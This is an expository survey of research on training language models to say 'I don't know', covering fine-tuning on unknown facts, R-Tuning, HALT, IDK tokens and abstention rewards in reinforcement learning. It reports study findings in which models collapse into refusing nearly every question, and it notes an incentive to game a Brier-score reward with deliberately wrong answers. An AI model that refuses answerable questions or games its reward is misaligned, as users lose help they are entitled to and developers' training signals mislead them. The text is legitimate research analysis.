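*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the more thorough estimates of what a model knows. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and took the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones from each prompt, 170 in all. For 36% of the facts, none of the 170 answers was right, and the researchers called these facts unknown. The most likely answer was right in all ten prompts for only 24%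 of the facts. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. Knowledge in this sense is a matter of degree, so developers have to choose a cutoff.

Grading a single answer per question also sets a cutoff, though less visibly. Suppose a model's best guess is right for 60% of a group of questions that it can't tell apart. Then 60% of the targets are answers and 40% are abstentions, and the loss is lowest when the model gives answering a probability of 60% and abstaining 40%. A program that picks the most likely response will therefore answer every question in the group. If the best guess were right only 40% of the time, the program would abstain on all of them. The confidence threshold is 50%, the same as with a penalty of one point per error. Developers can raise the threshold by changing the mix of examples.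 Including four copies of each abstention, for instance, raises it to 80%.

### Why unfamiliar facts teach a model to invent

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to guess instead of abstaining, even if every training answer is true. Suppose an annotator correctly gives an obscure person's birthday, which the base model has never seen. The model can reduce its loss by memorising the date, but also by learning to give some date whenever a question asks for one. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in their unfamiliar training examples. A model trained to give dates it hasn't seen will invent dates for other unfamiliar people, but training it to answer "I don't know" to such questions should make it abstain.

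Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of training facts that PaLM did not already know. PaLM learned these unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so they did little harm at first. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, removing the unknown facts beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the training facts, and the unknown ones had done a lot of harm. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on facts that PaLM had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period. A model trained only on facts that PaLM sometimes got right had almost the same overall score at both points (43.6% and 43.2%).

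Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, so memorising where places are could cause errors about who founded a company. But a habit of guessing doesn't easily explain why a model would lose answers it used to know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Kaplan and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to "factual forgetting", in which new facts interfere with the network's record of old ones. These explanations are compatible and suggest that part of the harm is a loss of knowledge, which abstention would at best hide.

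Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect on longer responses. They split human-written answers into individual claims, checked which ones the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model could recall, and made three versions of the training data. Each version had 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions, and the versions were meant to differ only in the share of claims in the answers that the base model could recall. They then asked each trained model for 500 biographies.

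| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The same 302 abstentions had a large effect when every other answer contained only known claims, and almost none when half the claims were unknown. This is likely because the mixed data also contained many examples of stating things the model didn't know, which weakened the effect of the abstentions. The all-known model was more accurate partly because it declined to answer about so many people, and it gave fewer true claims in total. Becker and colleagues also did not control for the number of claims per training answer, which averaged 16.5 in the all-known version and 12.6 in the all-unknown version.

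In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, relabelling facts the model didn't know as "I don't know" prevented most of the harm from training on them. When half the training facts were unknown, ordinary fine-tuning with early stopping got 43.0% of test questions right and 57.0% wrong. After relabelling, the model got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Per 100 questions, it gave about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, this improves the score when the penalty for an error is more than about a fifth of a point. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% both with early stopping and after 50 passes through the training data.

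### Marking whole answers as sure or unsure

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this approach. The pretrained model first answers each training question once. The training target for that question then consists of the correct answer, a question asking whether the model is sure, and the words "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, the program follows every answer with the same question about whether the model is sure, and can withhold answers that get the response "I am unsure".

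The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in the target even when the model had answered the question incorrectly, so its training data include the kind of fact that Gekhman and colleagues later found harmful to train on. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass over the data when they trained with R-Tuning, which probably limited the harm.

The R-Tuning paper measured success by average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. It also gained 10 and 13 points on two tests of subjects left out of its training. The two smaller models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, gained at most 2.3 points on any test, and each did worse with R-Tuning on one of its four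 tests.

R-Tuned models declined to answer 87–99% of questions that had no answer, such as those about made-up concepts. Models with ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35%, even when the prompt allowed them to. But the test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### Cutting an answer where the errors begin

Labelling whole answers works poorly when the answers are long. If a biography contains ten facts and a model gets each right 90% of the time, the whole biography will be right only 35% of the time. Labelling it correct only when every fact is right would usually train the model to decline, even though nine of its ten facts were probably right.

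In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) build training examples by grading the parts of a model's answer. The pretrained model writes a response, and a program splits it into fragments, such as single facts, reasoning steps or lines of code. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, grades the fragments against a reference solution or a Wikipedia article. The facts in a biography are mostly independent, so the training target leaves out the wrong ones. In mathematics, medicine and programming, later fragments depend on earlier ones, so the target keeps everything before the first error and ends with "Unsure from here".

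Developers can choose how cautious the model should be. They sample five responses per question, rank them by the share of correct fragments, and use a setting called α to pick which one becomes the target. A low α picks a lower-ranked response, which gives a lower estimate of the model's ability. One training question gives a triangle and a rectangle that both have a base of 8 and a height of 5, and asks what fraction of the rectangle the triangle covers. At the most cautious setting, the target stops after giving the triangle's area, 20. At the middle setting, it also gives the rectangle's area, 40, and at the least cautious setting, it continues to the answer, one half.

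With the cautious setting, 87% of the fragments that a single 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave across the four subjects were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness, meaning correct fragments as a share of those a full answer needs, averaged 25%. For every 100 fragments needed, the model gave roughly 25 right and 4 wrong with the cautious setting, compared with 47 right and 45 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. The cautious setting is therefore better if a wrong fragment does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

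That calculation treats all fragments alike, which suits biographies better than programs. Half a program usually won't run, and a solution that stops before the final answer may be of little use. Excluding ties, a judge model rated a less cautious version's biographies better than the original Llama's 66% of the time, but its code better only 42% of the time. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* also describes a variant that keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain". This variant may suit code better, because its unmarked fragments were about as accurate as the standard version's and the user still received a full answer to check.

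HALT requires a separately trained model for each value of α, so a user can't make a HALT model more cautious by stating a higher threshold.

### An extra token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, change the loss itself and need no questions or graded answers. They add an "IDK" token to the vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's likeliest token is not the one that comes next, part of the target moves to IDK:

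loss = −(1 − λ) ln p(actual token) − λ ln p(IDK)

λ = ½ × (1 − p(actual token) / p(likeliest token))

Suppose a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3 after "Paris is the capital of". Then λ is 0.25, and the target is 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If the model's most likely token is correct, λ is zero and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus −ln(1 − p(IDK)). The added term discourages the model from abstaining when it can predict the text.

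λ never exceeds one half, so IDK never outweighs the actual token in a single target. It can still become the model's likeliest prediction, because IDK is the same token every time while the actual token varies. If a model gives one birthday a probability of 10% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364, λ is about 0.49 for any of those 364 dates. Over many such people, IDK receives nearly half the target while the dates share the remainder. Without the cap on λ and the extra penalty, the models learned to predict IDK almost everywhere.

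Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on about a billion tokens and tested how well it completed factual sentences. The percentages of right, wrong and declined completions below are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Test | Before: right / wrong | After: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 / 48.0 | 52.0 / 19.7 / 28.3 |
| LAMA Google-RE (facts about people) | 48.1 / 51.9 | 40.6 / 16.5 / 42.9 |
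| PopQA | 35.5 / 64.5 | 20.5 / 5.7 / 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, the model avoided more than half its errors without losing any right answers overall. On PopQA, it lost over 40% of its right answers. Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed little, so the new objective caused the improvement. Another method sampled several answers from the original model and accepted one only if most of them agreed in meaning. This worked almost as well (52.5% right and 24.1% wrong on TriviaQA), but it takes extra computation for every question. Training with the new objective failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, whose predictions became close to random during training.

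A "wrong" prediction is one that doesn't match the corpus. If Sydney appears as Australia's capital in the corpus 70% of the time and the model has learned those frequencies, IDK receives less than 9% of the target on average, and Sydney remains the most likely answer. The loss also trains the model toward IDK when it is only choosing between two acceptable wordings. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names, where a mismatch is more likely to be a factual error.

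### Labels that go out of date

R-Tuning and HALT label their examples before fine-tuning starts, but fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. During training, the model may become able to answer a question it first got wrong, while the target for that question is still "I don't know". The IDK token avoids this problem because λ depends on the model's current predictions. Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining avoids it by grading new answers throughout training.

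Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, suggest that stale labels are one cause of over-abstention. They cite an earlier experiment in which simple relabelling cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. To see how far fine-tuning shifts a model's knowledge, they briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it. On MMLU, its score rose on 69% of the questions where it had initially scored below one half.

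That figure probably overstates the problem. The score on MMLU was the probability the model gave the right option, so a tiny rise counted as an improvement even if the model's answer didn't change. On TriviaQA, where the score was the share of ten sampled answers that were right, only 12–23% of such questions improved.

Zhu and colleagues then dropped the abstention examples whose scores had risen, and favoured examples on which the model was clearly certain or clearly uncertain. Llama 3's results on MMLU, as percentages of questions, were:

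| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| Simple relabelling | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| Selection by certainty only | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 |
| Certainty, with stale labels removed | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 |

The full method scored best on the paper's own measure, which here amounts to a penalty of about two points per error. But it declined more questions than simple relabelling did and got fewer right. If stale labels were a main cause of over-abstention, removing them should have increased the number of right answers, but it did so in only one of the four comparisons on the tests that matched the training data. The method made abstention more selective, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that stale labels cause over-abstention. All the relabelled training sets also had four abstentions for every answer, which by itself pushes a model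 towards declining.

### Learning what hard questions look like

A model can also match its labels by learning which kinds of question tend to have "I don't know" as the target, without estimating whether it can answer a particular question. Two questions about birthdays may look almost identical even though the model can answer only one correctly. Zhu and colleagues compared questions by the model's internal activity and found many similar pairs with opposite labels. A model that can't distinguish the questions in a pair will tend to treat them alike, and with enough abstentions in the data it will decline both.

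Becker and colleagues' results show how training on abstentions can affect unrelated requests. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims that the base model can't recall from the training answers, and substitutes an abstention if too little remains. A model trained on these answers declined 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the 30 asked for creative writing, where there is usually no fact to get wrong. The training data contained some needless abstentions, so the model may partly have been copying those.

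On another test, half the questions were ordinary and half contained an invented concept. The Recall Rewrite model declined 79% of the questions with invented concepts, compared with 51% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it also declined about 47% of the ordinary questions, compared with 24%. Some of the abstentions on ordinary questions may have been right, since a small model may not know the answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports fewer unnecessary abstentions than R-Tuning when training accounts for how well the model knows each example, instead of sorting examples into known and unknown.

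Training a model on labels that describe a different model's knowledge could separate the two explanations. If it abstained as accurately as a model trained on labels that describe its own knowledge, it would have learned which questions are hard in general, and its own uncertainty would have added nothing. The main experiments in these papers do not include that comparison.

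## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Unlike training on fixed labels, reinforcement learning grades a model's new responses throughout training. Whether this teaches a model to abstain depends on the reward for "I don't know". If only correct answers are rewarded, as in basic RLVR, models soon stop abstaining.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this loss. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions. The refusal rate fell in all twelve combinations of model and question set, to 2% or lower in nine of them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before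 training and 8% afterwards.

In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the words "starting from 1", several answers fit, including 37 and 21. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

To fix this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, and rewarded models for answering "I don't know" to these. The same Qwen model then refused 85% of unanswerable word problems and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Most accuracy losses on ordinary problems were five points or less, but three of the four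 models lost 7 to 10 points on a 2023 competition.

The factual test had no answerable questions, so the 99% could partly reflect a tendency to refuse anything that isn't mathematics. Refusing an answerable problem also earned zero, the same as getting it wrong, so a model that correctly classified a problem as answerable but had little chance of solving it still did best by guessing. The training taught models to detect missing information, which is different from detecting the limits of their own knowledge.

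### Comparing answers within a group

Most later work uses GRPO, in which each response in the group sampled for a question gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. Under a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, all eight responses get −1. No reward differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under a ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the mean is −0.75. The abstentions are then 0.75 above the mean and the wrong answers 0.25 below it, so the model learns to abstain more on this question.

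The table shows how far each kind of response is from the mean under the ternary reward, before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Right / wrong / abstained | Group mean | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 6 / 2 | −0.75 | none | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 / 5 / 2 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 / 3 / 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 / 1 / 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

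The group's mean reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention scores 0, so it is above the mean exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the 50% confidence threshold that a one-point penalty per error implies. Under the binary reward, an abstention is never above the mean, and it is below the mean whenever the group contains a right answer. Every such group trains the model to abstain less and no group trains it to abstain more, which explains the pattern that Shi and colleagues found.

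### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, a method they first released in September 2025, trained models with this ternary reward. The training questions came from CRAG, a factual test, and a larger language model judged the answers. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These are the averages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with documents, as percentages of questions:

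| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Ternary reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The ternary reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the binary reward. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The pattern was similar without documents, where the ternary reward led to 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong answers, compared with 36.7% and 63.3% for the binary reward.

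The TruthRL model abstained selectively. It declined 84.5% of a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, while the model with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrong. On school arithmetic, which was absent from its training, the TruthRL model declined only 2.7% of questions and was slightly more accurate than the original Llama. Llama trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the same arithmetic questions. But on MuSiQue, which has multi-step questions, the TruthRL model was wrong slightly more often than right (15.9% against 15.0%), so it would have scored better by declining every question.

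Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that zero works best. But they measured performance as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same scoring as the ternary reward. The last column below shows the CRAG results recalculated with a penalty of three points per error.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
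|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

At the higher penalty, the reward of 0.5 gives the best result, as the theory predicts. The best reward for training depends on how much harm errors will do when the model is used.

Two other experiments show that the method is sensitive to how responses are judged and rewarded. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule for matching answers, the trained model got almost nothing right and declined to answer about 96% of questions. The rule probably marked correct answers as wrong when their wording differed from the reference, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering. They also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed 256 times. This lowered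 the score slightly, which they attribute to labels going out of date as the model learns.

### The abstention trap

The same ternary reward can also make a model stop answering. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without retrieved documents. Before training, both models were wrong more often than right on these questions. Among the groups from which the models could learn anything about abstaining, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. In every such group, training favors abstaining, however small the difference in reward between abstaining and answering wrongly. Abstention therefore rises quickly at the start of training, before the model has had time to get better at answering. When the researchers used 64 questions per training step, the model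 soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

The proposed repair, KARL, has two parts. The first is a reward that depends on the group of answers sampled for a question. If at least one is right, the model evidently has some chance of answering correctly, so right answers receive 1, while wrong answers and abstentions receive −1. If none is right, abstentions receive 1 and wrong answers −1. The second part is a preliminary stage in which half the questions use a binary reward of 1 or 0. In that half, groups without a right answer have no effect on training, so the model can improve its answers first. The other half keeps the model abstaining sometimes.

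That habit was essential. When Gao and colleagues used the binary reward on all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage didn't restore the habit because there were no abstentions left to reward. When they skipped the first stage, the model got 36.0% of questions right, compared with 42.7% with the full method.

Each cell below gives the percentages of Natural Questions that a model got right, got wrong and declined.

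| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL kept more correct answers than the ternary reward, but it also made more errors. The two methods score the same at a penalty of 1.5 points per error for Llama and about 0.75 for Qwen, and the ternary reward does better at higher penalties. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that gives more weight to answering.

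One reason for the extra errors is that KARL's reward implies a lower threshold for answering. If the other seven responses in a group of eight are all attempts, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when each attempt has less than about a 20% chance of being right. KARL treats a question as within the model's ability if the model occasionally answers it correctly, which is a sensible way to encourage learning but a lenient standard for deciding what to tell a user.

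### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and one might expect it to stop a model that used to answer nearly everything from falling silent. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, published in August, prove that it can fail to do so. Let p be the probability that the model attempts a question, q its chance of being right if it does, and v the internal score that determines p, with v₀ its value in the reference model. The two forces on v are then

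push from the reward = p(1 − p) × [(1 + L)q − L]

pull towards the reference = p(1 − p) × β(v₀ − v)

Both terms contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model attempts half the time and about 0.001 when it attempts one time in a thousand. As the model approaches always abstaining, the reward does less to restore good answers, and the pull toward the reference model weakens at the same rate.

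This wouldn't matter if the model could set v separately for each question, because v would fall only where answering loses points. But a network's parameters are shared across questions, so an update that changes v for one question also changes it for others. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. An answer gains 0.45 points on average on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. If both kinds share the same v, the losses outweigh the gains and the model stops answering either kind.

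Che and colleagues identify three conditions that together allow collapse. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited internal signal, and abstaining must be a separate action the model can choose. A developer who watches only the reward curve would see steady improvement during collapse, because the model loses fewer points as it answers fewer questions, and its average reward rises towards zero.

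The researchers tested the mechanism on Qwen 2.5 models by making the first token a choice between answering and refusing. They measured the probability of answering on 500 questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps, although the model was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. The median stayed at 1 in a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell equally fast, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

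These experiments are good evidence that the collapse can happen without any loss of knowledge. They don't show how common it is, since Che and colleagues built the mixture of questions to meet their first condition and did not test refusals in free text. TruthRL's successes are compatible with their account. TruthRL used a penalty of one point, and Llama with retrieved documents was right slightly more often than wrong on CRAG before training. On Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues saw the trap, always answering would have lost points.

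When only one response in a group attempts an answer, GRPO also cancels the size of the penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If the eighth is right, its advantage is +2.65. So once attempts are rare, GRPO trains the model towards a threshold of 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. With a penalty of 4.5, it would teach the model to answer questions on which it has a 50–82% chance of being right, although those answers lose points on average.

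Discarding groups in which all the rewards are equal, a common way to save computation, doesn't prevent the collapse. Each training step becomes more effective but needs more samples, and Che and colleagues show that the two effects cancel. Reversing the direction of the divergence penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model would help, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero. They prefer to train the model without the option to abstain and have it report its confidence instead.

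### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

A simpler approach is to keep the option to abstain and tune its reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using multiple-choice medical questions and two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion). The models earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives the percentages of questions they got right, got wrong and declined to answer.

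| Reward for abstaining | Granite | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The results fit Che and colleagues' first condition closely. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right without the option to abstain, so answering everything would have given it an average reward of about −0.06. It abstained heavily once the reward for abstaining was higher than that. Qwen 3's average would have been 0.35, higher than any of the rewards for abstaining, and it never collapsed. The jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be chance, but smaller differences between rows could be, because the test had only about 100 questions.

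On open-ended mathematics, the reward had no effect on abstention because Granite almost never abstained. Jha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" before applying reinforcement learning. This model got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% and 34% for reinforcement learning alone. Per 100 questions, the added fine-tuning lost 31 right answers and avoided 8 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is about four points or more.

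*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) varies the credit for abstaining from one question to the next. It calculates p̂, the share of answers in a group that are right, excluding abstentions, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. It adds this after normalisation because changing the reward itself would also change the group mean. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, adding the bonus to the reward would cut the right answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54. Adding it after normalisation keeps the right answer's advantage at 2.12 and raises that of each abstention from 0.71 to 1.37.

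The bonus is positive when p̂ is below one half and negative when it is above, so TIAR strengthens the incentive on each side of the 50% threshold without moving it. The bonus is largest in groups with no right answer, the kind of group that led Gao and colleagues' models into the trap, so it might make collapse more likely on hard questions. The measured gains are small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests of when models should abstain, TIAR scored higher than the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy. Pan and colleagues report a single training run per model. Abstention and accuracy both collapsed with a bonus 0.3 times as large, but not with the plain reward or the full bonus, which suggests that the results vary a good deal from run to run.

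AWA-RL, from July 2026, applies the idea to search agents, models that look up evidence over several steps before they answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first measure how often an agent trained without abstention succeeds on each question. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the starting reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ

where p is that success rate, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, abstaining pays more than answering when p is below 50%. If γ is 0.2, the threshold falls to about 25%. During training, the program lowers the reward when the agent abstains more than these success rates would predict and raises it when the agent abstains less. This correction acts on the whole batch, so it can still push an agent that has stopped answering back the other way.

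A fixed reward for abstaining needed some correction because it could teach an agent to give up. With a reward of just 0.05, an agent that began reinforcement learning with no prior training in search refused 99.9% of the time. Searching takes many steps and an untrained agent rarely succeeds, so abstaining is the easiest way to earn any reward. An agent that had first learned from 5,000 example searches did not collapse into refusing, even with a fixed reward of 0.8.

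With that preparation, AWA-RL also made better use of its abstentions. The averages over three tests, as percentages, were:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

AWA-RL kept about four more right answers per 100 questions than the fixed reward, with nearly the same number of errors. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and Zhang and colleagues note that the best γ will depend on the model and the data. They also warn that a reward based on past success may teach agents to refuse more questions about groups and languages that the original model served badly.

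KARL, AWA-RL and the experiments with Granite all suggest that a model should be reasonably competent, and already abstain sometimes, before it is rewarded for abstaining. A model that can rarely answer correctly learns to give up, and the reward can't reinforce abstaining if the model never does it.

### Rewarding an honest confidence

The alternative is to make the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name RLCR. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

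Y − (c − Y)²

The second term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. It is 0 for a fully confident right answer and 1 for a fully confident wrong one.

If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when c equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the score averaged over all thresholds, so the model scores best on average by reporting its confidence honestly, and the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold.

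With the Brier penalty alone, a model could score better on hard questions by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. That answer has no penalty, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 even when the model states its confidence accurately. Including Y in the reward removes this incentive. When the stated confidence q matches the chance of being right, the expected reward is q², so the 30% answer earns 0.09 and the wrong answer earns 0. The model should therefore always give the answer most likely to be right.

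Che and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence still gets no training signal to improve, because the slope of q² at zero is zero. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, and gave it twice the weight in their experiments.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with that reward on the same mixture of questions that had made the models stop answering, and a program withheld every answer whose reported confidence was below the threshold. The answer rate rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended with an answer rate of 98%, an accuracy of 94% and a Brier score of 0.05. In a simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. Training on confidence produced an answer rate of 44.2%,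 compared with zero when abstention was rewarded directly.

Confidence doesn't collapse in the same way because the model reports it on every question. Each report is compared with a result, so the model keeps getting a training signal, which it would lose if it stopped answering. However, a small add-on that read the model's internal state supplied the confidence in these experiments, so they don't establish that a model can learn to state an equally good number in words. Che and colleagues cite a finding that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness. A judge that gives credit for hedged wording would also weaken the guarantee of honesty.

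### When a number is more useful than a refusal

A model that either answers or refuses applies one confidence threshold to every user. Suppose its answer has a 60% chance of naming the right part for a repair. Someone who can return the part for free should try it, but someone who would have to shut down a factory to fit it should not. A model trained with the usual ternary reward would give both people the same answer with no warning. A model that reported its 60% confidence with the answer would let each of them decide. A program can also turn reported confidences into refusals at any threshold a customer chooses, but nobody can recover an answer that the model withheld.

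A numerical confidence estimate is therefore better when users differ in how much an error would harm them, or when they can easily check a doubtful answer. For example, a historian with a library can look up a reference that is 30% likely to exist. An estimate is also useful in a larger system that compares several candidate answers, because a low-confidence answer may still be the best one available.

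Wei and colleagues argue for refusals because even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. This matters most when people are likely to ignore the model's stated confidence. Someone may copy an invented drug dose into their notes, for example, and leave out the "15%" beside it. A refusal is also safer when nobody has checked the model's confidence on similar questions, since confidence estimates that were accurate on trivia may be badly wrong on medicine. In such cases a developer can train the model to report its confidence and show users only the answers above a threshold.

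## Training models to check answers before giving them

A model can test an answer before giving it, for example by answering a related question and comparing the two answers. This helps only if the model is better at evaluating answers than producing them, which depends on the kind of question.

### When checking is easier than answering

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trial division can take 24 divisions, while checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this a computational gap between generation and verification. They also describe a factual gap, as when someone recognises a name on a list but can't recall it, and an aesthetic gap, as when a reader knows good prose but can't write it. For a language model, the format of the answer adds to the difference, because a verdict takes one choice between "yes"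 and "no", while a name may take several correct choices in a row from the whole vocabulary.

Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the model has to do the work again, as with 1241 × 123. Checking also fails when the model lacks the information, as with a birthday missing from the training data.

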